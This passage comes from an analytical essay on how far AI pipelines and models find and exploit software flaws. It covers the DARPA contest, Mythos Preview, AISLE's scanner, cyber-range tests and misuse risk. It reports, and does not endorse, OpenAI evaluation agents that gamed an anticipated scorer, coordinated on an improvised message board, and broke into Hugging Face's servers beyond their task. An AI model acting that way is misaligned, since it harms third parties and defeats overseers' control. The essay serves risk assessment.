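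It found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Java programs are often hard to fuzz because they expect highly structured input and because many of their flaws make the program hang or run out of memory.

The study tested two agents on repairs. One was a minimal loop, taken from Atlantis, that searches the code, writes a repair and tests it. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended before the organisers wrote the final's challenges. The other was the general-purpose Claude Code. Both received a working crash input and the crash report for every flaw, and each made up to three attempts in each of three runs. Two experts then manually checked the repairs that passed the automatic tests. The minimal loop correctly repaired 31 flaws and Claude Code repaired 33, for a combined total of 36 distinct flaws. Model use cost $222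 for the loop and $120 for Claude Code.

Against this baseline, six of the seven contest systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed, and together they found 22. Zhang and colleagues credit this largely to the models, because model-written inputs were the most common addition to plain fuzzing and few teams had improved the fuzzers in other ways. They also note that the systems from Trail of Bits, Theori and the FuzzingBrain team, which consisted mostly of basic fuzzing plus models, all found several flaws that fuzzing alone could not.

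The types of flaw support the same conclusion. Fifteen of the 22 came from challenges that supplied a recent code change, where a model can read the change and reason about what it breaks. Atlantis and BugBuster also had a conventional method for steering a fuzzer towards chosen code, but it led them to no flaws of this kind that systems without it missed. Other flaws in the group required a PDF with an embedded form, or text that became dangerous only after decoding. Models still failed at long exact calculations, such as producing an input that would pass through several steps of encryption.

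The baseline might have found more than 34 flaws with a different fuzzer, a longer run or better starting inputs. The repair agents had an easier task than the contest systems, which had to find each flaw first and handle dozens at once. Many of the researchers had belonged to Team Atlanta, and the fuzzing setup came from Atlantis, though members of two other finalist teams and the organisers were also co-authors. Most importantly, nobody has measured the contest systems with one component removed at a time, because Zhang and colleagues considered this too expensive.

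### Why reliability decided the ranking

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, mostly because it stayed in operation. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive at first, but Buttercup almost stopped scoring after the third phase and RoboDuck after the fourth, while Atlantis kept scoring to the end.

The probable cause was Wireshark, whose 47 test drivers took up about 21 gigabytes each once compiled, or roughly a terabyte in total. A system that managed its disk space badly could crash. This is Zhang and colleagues' best hypothesis, but the teams' logs are too incomplete to confirm it. The organisers had meant many of the planted flaws in Wireshark to be easy to find, so a system that was still running could collect points there with ordinary fuzzing.

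Other failures were just as mundane. BugBuster earned the second-highest score for proofs but lost most of its points for repairs because of a bug in its submission code. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory, and the system never recovered. Even Atlantis failed without warning on every challenge based on Apache POI. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs.

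Accuracy also affected the ranking. RoboDuck had earned about seven points more than Buttercup before penalties, but it lost 16 points for bursts of incorrect submissions and dropped to third place. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that used only the baseline techniques but ran them reliably could have finished in the top three.

Team Atlanta nearly failed too. Its system, Atlantis, skipped repairs in any file with "fuzz" in its path, to avoid changing the test drivers by mistake. A few hours before the deadline, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names, so the rule could have stopped Atlantis from repairing anything. The team removed the rule in time.

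All this is evidence of how much the engineers contributed, but they did much of that work to meet a rule of the contest. An attacker can watch a pipeline, free up disk space and restart it after a crash. An attacker also loses no points for bad submissions and doesn't need to repair anything. A low contest score is therefore weak evidence that a system would be of little use to someone who could look after it. Carney made a related point in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), saying that the scoreboard did not accurately represent what the teams' systems could do.

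### Who deserves the credit?

If the systems found 54 planted flaws and plain fuzzing could not find 22 of them, then fuzzing could find the other 32, or about 60%. The remaining 40% or so needed something more, usually a model. BugBuster's result is consistent with this. It was built around traditional fuzzing, used models only in supporting roles, and spent just $1,100 on them, yet it produced 41 correct proofs, almost as many as Atlantis.

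Older tools contributed much less to the repairs. In every system, a model wrote the repairs, and conventional software rebuilt and tested the program. The two baseline agents could also repair 27 of the 43 flaws that the contest systems repaired. The engineers' additional checks may explain the other 16, but so may better models, since several teams used Claude Sonnet 4 or OpenAI's o3, which were newer than the model in the minimal loop. The baseline agents also repaired nine flaws that none of the contest systems repaired. The contest systems failed on these mainly because they had not found the flaw, had run out of time or had broken down.

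The engineers chose the methods, connected the models to the fuzzers, collected starting inputs in advance, and built everything that kept the systems running. Without that work, the models would have had nothing to run their inputs on. The systems also needed the models, and would have missed most of the 22 harder flaws and made almost none of the repairs without them. Because these contributions depended on each other, they do not add up to 100%. The engineers' share therefore cannot be counted as a number of flaws, and there is no single answer to how much of the achievement was theirs.

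The risk of misuse depends on how much the systems add to what existing tools can do. The contest systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and plain fuzzing found 34, a difference of about 32 percentage points. The gain is substantial, but this compares the combined results of seven systems with one simple setup, so it probably overstates what models added for any single team. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about older tools holds for flaws in C, where fuzzing alone did well, but much less for Java. Attackers can also use the advantage that models had on recent code changes, because open-source projects publish their changes.

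Models mattered more than the competitors had expected. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the contest, said in the podcast that the competitors were sceptical at first and thought traditional program analysis would win.

### From a crash to an attack

The systems proved that software could crash, but they did not build attacks. Some had a component called an "exploit agent", but it was meant to trigger the flaw, not to take control of a machine. A crash can be enough for an attacker who only wants to shut down a service. Taking control usually requires an exploit, which can be hard to build, as with the FFmpeg flaw.

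The gap between triggering a flaw and doing harm with it is narrower for some types of flaw. The planted flaws included command injection, which lets an attacker trick a program into running a command hidden in its input. A proof that triggers such a flaw may need only a different command to do harm, if an outsider can send the same input to the real program and not just to a test driver.

All seven teams have released their systems, and Zhang and colleagues list automated exploit generation among the ways others could misuse the designs. Of the five stages of the theft described earlier, the contest systems performed only the second, finding a vulnerability.

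## Does the capability come from the pipeline or from the model inside it?

The DARPA systems had so many interdependent parts that nobody could fully separate the models' contribution from the engineers'. In April 2026, two companies drew opposite conclusions about the model's contribution from the same few software flaws, and each conclusion favoured the company's own product. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found and exploited serious flaws with very little software around it. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, replied that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the same analysis, and that the advantage lay in the surrounding system.

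### What Anthropic reported

The simple set-up that found the FFmpeg flaw also produced Anthropic's other headline results. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw lets an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, the internet's standard connection protocol. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

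In the most serious published result, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of the machine. The researchers had added only a request to write exploits, so that they could tell which bugs were most severe. The model worked for several hours with no human help after the first prompt. Anthropic claims that the model found nearly all of its thousands of zero-days without human steering.

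We learn more about the model by comparing models than from any single discovery. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. They also ran their models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused many crashes but never took control of a program, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten.

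These results had limits. The Firefox exploits ran in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, which normally confines an attack. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it couldn't exploit any of them after several thousand scans. Its successful Linux exploits needed an account on the machine. The researchers worked with the model to make some browser exploits more severe.

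Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports, which prove that a document existed but not that its contents are correct. Human review gives the claims some support, since hired experts examined 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

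### Eight small models and one function

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, tested whether other models could detect the same flaws. He gave eight models the single function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and asked them to assess it for vulnerabilities. He also gave them some context, including that the function handles login data from the network and that the sender controls the length of one field. Each model got one request and had no tools.

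All eight models found the flaw, a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, has 3.6 billion active parameters, the ones it uses to process each token (a small unit of text). It cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The OpenBSD flaw was harder. It occurs when numbers are so far apart that subtracting them causes an overflow, which makes the program accept a value as both too low and too high. Only GPT-OSS-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, explained the flaw fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw very well, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

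Fort also tested models on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but is harmless. Several small models recognised this, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. He concluded that ability in security is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size or price and no model is best at every task. He argued that a company should therefore invest in the system that selects code for the models and checks their answers. The Java test is weak support for this, because Fort first ran it in May 2025 and Anthropic's newer models have since passed it.

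### What the test left out

Someone looking for an unknown flaw does not know which function to copy out. Fort accepted this and called his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. But he replied that a well-designed pipeline would supply the same kind of narrow context.

This is right about the code but less so about the hints. A program can cut a codebase into functions mechanically, but it can't identify the particular function that needs the hint Fort gave for OpenBSD, to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. It can try a standard list of hints on every function, but a longer list means more requests and more false alarms.

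False alarms were a serious weakness. A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and found that it still reported a vulnerability. This prompted Fort to add a test two days after his article appeared. He ran six models three times each on both the original and the repaired code. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code.

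False alarms could severely hamper a real search. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 functions contain a flaw, and that a model reports all 10 but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions. It would produce 10 correct reports and 6,660 false ones, or one correct report in every 667. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code than on repaired code, since a repaired function looks very much like a flawed one. GPT-OSS-120b made no mistakes in its three runs on the repaired code, but a model that is wrong half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of doing the same.

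The test also involved no working exploits. Fort told the models which of FreeBSD's protections were missing, and they explained sensibly how an attacker might use the flaw. He then asked how to get around a limit on the size of the attack code. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution. Several suggested others that looked plausible, but nobody ran them. Fort himself thought that Mythos Preview's real advantage was in inventing such a solution.

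### A cheap scanner for whole codebases

AISLE answered the criticism about isolated code with an experiment. Fort's *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, an open-source scanner of about 1,700 lines that sends every file in a codebase through the same three stages. First, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the file does and where untrusted data enters. A second request uses that briefing to look for flaws. Further requests then challenge each finding over several rounds, with a text search of the whole codebase available, and a final one determines whether the finding is kept. The models cannot run code or choose what to look at next, so nano-analyzer is close to a pure example of a purpose-built pipeline.

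Fort first tested the pipeline on the 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, using versions from before and after the flaw was fixed. Three of the models had also been used in the earlier single-request test, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Found the flaw, single request | Found the flaw, scanner | No false alarm after repair, single request | No false alarm after repair, scanner |
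|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The scanner stopped GPT-OSS-20b from raising this false alarm but led to one missed detection. The comparison is inexact because the scanner received a whole file instead of one function. A run on the repaired file also counted as correct if it did not report this flaw, even if it reported other nonexistent flaws.

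Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's checks. With help from coding assistants, his team reviewed the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence scores, and some were real. FreeBSD's maintainer for the file-sharing code confirmed one bug. The article's heading refers to two confirmed bugs, but its text describes only one confirmation. The team also reproduced a memory error that had been in the networking code for about 26 years. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating how serious it was. All the scans and tests together cost under $100 in model use.

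This answers the objection that small models work only when somebody shows them the right function, but it doesn't show that they can match Mythos Preview. Nobody built an exploit here either, and Fort's published tests of the scanner don't include the OpenBSD flaw. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its prompts were also written for memory errors in C and C++, such as the FreeBSD flaw. The final selection needed people and more capable assistants, and the $100 doesn't fully cover their work.

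### What practitioners found

Cloudflare tested both sides of the dispute by running Mythos Preview and other models in the same harness on its own code. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers more than fifty of the company's repositories. Cloudflare's engineers estimate that one session with a general coding agent can usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of 100,000 lines before the context window fills. A coding agent also follows one idea at a time, while a search for flaws requires thousands of narrow investigations.

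Their pipeline therefore runs about fifty hunting agents at once and makes another pass over areas they covered poorly. A later stage checks whether an attacker's input can reach a flaw from outside, including through other programs that use the same code. The engineers consider this stage the most important, since a flaw that no outsider can reach may not matter.

Cloudflare treats the models as interchangeable. One model searches for flaws and a different one judges the findings, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Different models find different shares of the bugs in the same code. Cloudflare's engineers call the harness "the bit that lasts". They took about six weeks to get from their first set of instructions to a system that covered 128 repositories.

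This contradicts Anthropic's experience less than it may seem to, because Carlini and colleagues had already built a thin pipeline around the general agent by dividing the files among many copies of the model and filtering their reports. SecWest's conference abstract *From Discovery to Patch* claims that a system with purpose-built context management finds substantially more vulnerabilities than Claude Code.

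But Cloudflare's engineers also found that the model mattered. Other frontier models in their harness found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" as Mythos Preview and sometimes reasoned about them better than expected. However, they usually stopped after describing a bug and didn't establish whether an attacker could exploit it. Mythos Preview combined several minor bugs into one serious attack and tested the result.

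*From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes the workflow that the French security company Quarkslab used to find flaws in FreeRDP, an open-source program for controlling another computer remotely. Conventional analysis first turns the code into a graph that AI agents can query. The agents then go through stages of analysis, testing, combining flaws and exploitation. A researcher checks every important step and decides which leads deserve more time. The workflow uncovered two flaws that an attacker can combine to run code on the user's machine.

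Lair attributes the advantage to the system around the model. His result shows that a staged workflow can get as far as an exploit, but a researcher directed the workflow and kept contributing long after the design was finished. The result is therefore better evidence of what a skilled team can do with AI than of what a pipeline can do alone.

### Exploits depended more on the model

The best controlled comparison comes from ExploitBench, which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built around 41 repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Each model receives a flaw and its repair and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit, and automatic checks measure how far it gets. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report that every model could reach or trigger the flaws. In the shared harness,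 Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of them. No other model did so for any flaw in that harness, though one did for two flaws with a proprietary scaffold.

In this test, better scaffolding raised one model's result from zero to two, while a better model in the ordinary harness reached 21. Anthropic ran its own models, but the benchmark's authors checked the results and transcripts.

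A larger benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 known flaws. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built exploits for 157 of them and Opus 4.6 for 15, a ratio of about ten to one. When Cheng and colleagues also counted attacks that succeeded through a different flaw, the totals rose to 226 and 36, and the ratio fell to about six to one. Some security protections were off in these runs, so the figures don't directly measure how well the models would do against well-protected machines.

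The security company Forescout saw a similar pattern when it gave several models tools and let them work as agents. All of them completed two benchmark tasks in vulnerability research and half built a simple exploit, but only two built an exploit in a more complex case.

Human help can make up for some of the difference. Carlini and colleagues report that an outside research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw, but had to guide the model. flyingpenguin's sceptical article, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, puts the time needed with Opus 4.6 at four hours. This is a fair objection to treating the exploit as proof of a unique ability, though Carlini and colleagues describe that exploit as one of their simplest. Another AI system found two flaws behind an attack on GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, but PentesterLab (2026), a security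 training company, judged that turning them into an exploit had clearly taken substantial human work.

### Substitutes or complements?

One reading of this evidence is that the pipeline and the model are substitutes, so a good pipeline can make a weak model dangerous. The other is that they are complements, so each makes the other more valuable. To tell which is true for a given task, one can compare how much the same pipeline adds to a weak model and to a strong one:

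- substitutes: the pipeline adds more to the weak model
- complements: the pipeline adds more to the strong model

The answer can depend on the length of the task. Suppose a weak model gets a step right in 10% of tries and a strong model in 60%. Suppose also that the pipeline allows ten independent tries per step and identifies successes without error. The chances of completing the task are as follows.

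| Task | Weak model alone | Weak model in pipeline | Strong model alone | Strong model in pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 10% | 65% | 60% | over 99% |
| Five steps, all needed | 0.001% | 12% | 8% | over 99% |

On a single step, the pipeline adds 55 percentage points to the weak model's success rate and about 40 to the strong model's, so pipeline and model are substitutes. On a chain of five steps, it adds only 12 points for the weak model but about 92 for the strong one, so they are complements. The same models and pipeline produce both results because the weak model's remaining failures with the pipeline compound over the five steps, while the strong model has almost none left.

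Finding a flaw often resembles the single step. A model has to identify a problem in a small piece of code, and a pipeline can run it on every piece, repeat the runs, and filter the answers. In AISLE's tests on the repaired code, the scanner helped GPT-OSS-20b a great deal but could not help GPT-OSS-120b, which had made no mistakes to correct. Substitution is therefore the better reading for flaws that small models can recognise. It fits less well for subtle flaws, such as the one in OpenBSD, and for covering a large codebase, because Cloudflare found that even Mythos Preview needed a harness for that.

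Building an exploit is more like the chain, because several steps have to work together and one that the model can't do may block the rest. The results from ExploitBench and Cloudflare show that the scaffolds available in spring 2026 could not replace a strong model at this task. They are weaker evidence that the scaffolds added more to Mythos Preview than to other models, since neither tested Mythos Preview without a scaffold. Scaffolds and strong models still seem more likely to be complements than substitutes, because a pipeline's retries and checks, its main tools, help little when the model almost never produces a step that passes.

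### What this means for misuse

If a good pipeline can make up for a weaker model in finding flaws, limiting access to the strongest models will not stop skilled people from searching for zero-days. They can run open-weight models themselves, and no provider will see their requests. False alarms are also less of a problem for an attacker than for a defender, because a maintainer has to examine every credible report, while an attacker can start with the most promising candidates and stop at the first useful flaw. The attacker still needs some way to recognise a useful flaw, which for AISLE meant review by people with more capable AI assistants.

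With the weaker models, an attacker who has found a flaw often still needs an expert to write the exploit, and needs that help for each new target rather than just once, when designing the pipeline. Groups that already employ such experts gain the most, because the pipeline does much of the searching and the experts can concentrate on writing exploits. A group without them may end up with a long list of crashes that it can't turn into working exploits.

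That protection may not last, because the owner of a pipeline can replace its model with a stronger one. If pipelines and models are complements, a pipeline that produces few exploits today could then produce many with little new design work. Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months. Designs also spread quickly. Nine days after Cloudflare described its eight-stage system, PentesterLab (2026) listed an open-source agent based on it.

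A strong model can also replace some of the designer's skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning, but they don't report how often such requests failed. Cloudflare's engineers, who did have security expertise, used the same model to improve their harness. As models get better at finding and exploiting flaws and at improving harnesses, fewer would-be attackers will need a skilled designer.

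## Does the discount still ease worries about autonomous agents?

It was right to discount pipeline results as evidence for worrying about autonomous agents, because success at steps that people laid out does not show that a model can plan a long operation or would pursue aims of its own. But the discount applies only to evidence from pipelines. During 2026, models in general agent loops completed long attacks without a designer laying out the steps, and in July hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

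### A 32-step attack in a general loop

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent has to reach a protected database and copy sensitive data, which takes 32 steps, such as exploring the network, stealing login details and moving from one machine to the next. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

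*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold as a standard "ReAct-style" agent, a common version of the simple loop that general agents use. The testers supplied hacking tools and a way to condense the record of a long attempt, but they did not prescribe a sequence of stages. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

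These results require far more reliability than the unaided model had in the earlier example of a five-stage theft. That model had one try at each stage and succeeded 60% of the time. Over 32 steps, it would finish about once in 13 million attempts. To finish 3 attempts in 10, an agent has to get through each step about 96% of the time on average, and to finish 6 in 10, about 98%. A general agent can manage this partly because it reads the result of every command and can try something else when a step fails. AISI found that models kept making progress as they used more tokens, which fits this explanation. The model itself did much of the checking and retrying that pipeline designers had to build in.

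The test was easy in some important ways. Nobody was defending the network, it had no defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The agent started with access to the network and instructions to attack it. The experts who built the network had arranged its vulnerabilities in a chain that led to the database, so there was a route for the agent to find. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but AISI could not say how it would do against well-defended ones.

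### A network with no planted route

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from a harder simulation, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its builders did not plant a route for an attacker. They spent five months on it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

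| Simulated network | Model | Attempts completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every run it finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

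The agents received only an objective, which was to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how they formed hypotheses about the services they faced, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. None of AISI's earlier simulations had produced this behaviour. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took 15.4 hours or less, and the median cost was $168.

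Zero Energy answers the objection about the planted route, but it had other limits. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to alarms. A configuration mistake also gave the models easier access to the internal network than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute called the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than it observed.

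Results on real products are less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware that sets the model an objective without planting a flaw for it to find. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in one generation, but the newer model still failed most of the medium tasks.

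### The Hugging Face incident

In all these tests, people told the models what to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to.

OpenAI had set them a different task, as part of measuring its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 known flaws. It had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, all meant to be isolated from one another. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks. They found that each agent's instructions were to exploit its target through one specified vulnerability, with a warning that any other approach would fail.

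About 1,200 agents instead found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to connected systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Many had stopped the day before, probably because an outside process had ended their runs.

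The trouble began with 198 of the 898 tasks, which no model has ever solved and which seem to have been impossible. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic scorer to read their records and reject answers reached in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, though OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind.

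Nobody had designed the agents' scaffolding for such an attack. OpenAI used a generic prompt and gave the agents ordinary evaluation tools, though some had much larger computing budgets than its products allow. The agents organised their own work. One divided the search for ways to fool the scorer into projects and assigned work to hundreds of others. Agents also wrote shared tools, stored their findings where others could use them, and agreed on signals for stopping work that might interfere with another agent's.

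Cloudflare's engineers had added much the same things to their pipeline by hand, because a single agent could not cover enough ground. The incident supports their case against single agents, since Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. But it also shows that a human doesn't have to design the division of labour.

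The evidence about how well the agents cooperated is weaker than the evidence about what they did to Hugging Face. The investigators relied on data from OpenAI and could read only a small part of it themselves. They used AI agents for most of the analysis, and warn that these agents may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the attackers were.

### Human work in training and in the loop

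A sceptic can rightly reply that people also built the general loop and its tools and trained the model. In this incident, for example, an internal OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Some training tasks had also rewarded it for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and this behaviour became more common during part of the training. The agents' conduct in July therefore came partly from what people had rewarded earlier.

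However, this reply affects who deserves the credit more than how dangerous the agent is. The discount eased worries about agents because an agent acting alone would lack a pipeline's designer. The people who trained the model will be absent too, but what they taught it remains in its parameters. In the earlier notation, S(t, none) requires success without a designer at the time of the task, no matter how the model acquired the ability.

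The reply is stronger against claims about other fields. A pipeline is built for one kind of task, while a general loop serves many. Intensive training in hacking falls somewhere between the two, and success after such training is weak evidence that the same model could run a laboratory or a complicated fraud without help. The best test is a task for which neither the scaffold nor the training supplied the whole method. Zero Energy comes close, because its builders had not planned any route that training could have taught, but it is still a test of hacking.

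### Where long tasks still need people

Another reply is that agents still often need people during long tasks. The investigators of the incident saw this when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 records, most of them very long, spending roughly $400,000 over six days. The model wrote more than a thousand pages but often failed to highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

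Yet GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. This contrast is probably due to the feedback each kind of work provides. An agent that tries a stolen password learns at once whether it works, and many other steps in a break-in can be checked against the target in the same way. An agent that summarises a long record gets no signal when it misses the main point. The sceptic's reply is therefore strong for work that depends on judgement but weaker for hacking.

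It also goes out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, succeeded in every run it finished. AISI also tracks the length of hacking task, measured by the time an expert would need, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates for the longest tasks are uncertain because they are based on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

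### Ability and motive

The last reply is that an AI system able to attack may not want to. The tests on simulated networks provide no evidence about motive, because the testers told the models to attack. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI describes the attack as a by-product of that effort. The incident therefore provides some evidence about motive, but it does not show an AI system with ambitions of its own.

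But an agent without such ambitions can still cause harm outside its instructions if it pursues an assigned goal by means that nobody permitted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a simple drive for a high score would not explain.

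The sceptic's stronger argument is that the conditions were unusual. A research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack, and the safeguards of OpenAI's products were absent. OpenAI also blames the impossible tasks, the models' persistence over long periods, and the messages that drew other agents away from their work. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the harness and prompt from OpenAI's products. A scaffold can therefore make an agent safer as well as more capable.

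A hundredfold reduction is valuable, but the number of incidents also depends on how often people run the model. If the safer version runs 100 times as often, the expected number of incidents is about the same as before. Anyone who runs the model in a different harness may also lose the protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in tests does not establish that a model will behave reliably in other settings.

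### How much of the discount survives?

The discount still holds as a rule for interpreting pipelines. Citing the DARPA systems as proof that autonomous agents were dangerous would still read too much into them. In software security, however, the rule is no longer very reassuring, because better evidence is now available.

The earlier likelihood ratio shows how much better the evidence is. If a sceptic gives odds of 1 to 20 that models can work out a long attack by themselves, a pipeline success with a ratio of 1.2 raises the probability only from about 5% to 6%. A model that can find its own methods might complete Zero Energy 90% of the time, and one that can only follow methods might do so 1% of the time. The ratio would then be 90, and a single success would raise the probability from about 5% to 82%. These figures are invented, but a sceptic who doubted them would still have to explain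 12 successes in 12 attempts.

The discount eases worries more in fields where only pipelines have produced impressive results. In software, the main uncertainties are how well agents would do against an alert security team and how often they would attack without being told to, and the discount doesn't help resolve either.

The same results make misuse more worrying. The argument about misuse assumed a wrongdoer who could design a pipeline, but where a general agent is good enough, a wrongdoer needs only an objective and access to the model. The number of people able to do harm, N in the earlier formula, then includes many who could not have built a pipeline. If one in 10,000 of them has a harmful aim, increasing N from 1,000 to 50,000 raises the chance that at least one does from about 10% to over 99%.

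Access is still an obstacle because ordinary customers face safeguards that the testers had switched off. Open-weight models offer a way around this, but they are less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested in mid-2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models. Safeguards hardly interfered with the tests of open-weight models, but GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones. If the same delay applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

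Skilled designers will probably keep an advantage even then. Help Net Security reports that better scaffolding or a person steering the agent could improve on the Zero Energy results, though the testers did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

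## What does a pipeline cost, and who can build one?

If skilled designers keep an advantage over people who merely have access to a model, the danger of misuse depends partly on how many people can build a good pipeline and how much it costs them. Some published prices are very low, around $20 for a previously unknown flaw, but most cover only the use of the model and leave out the cost of designing the system and checking its results.

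### Building costs and running costs

A pipeline has a fixed cost F, which its builders pay once, and a running cost v, which they pay for each finding. If it produces n findings, each costs on average

F/n + v

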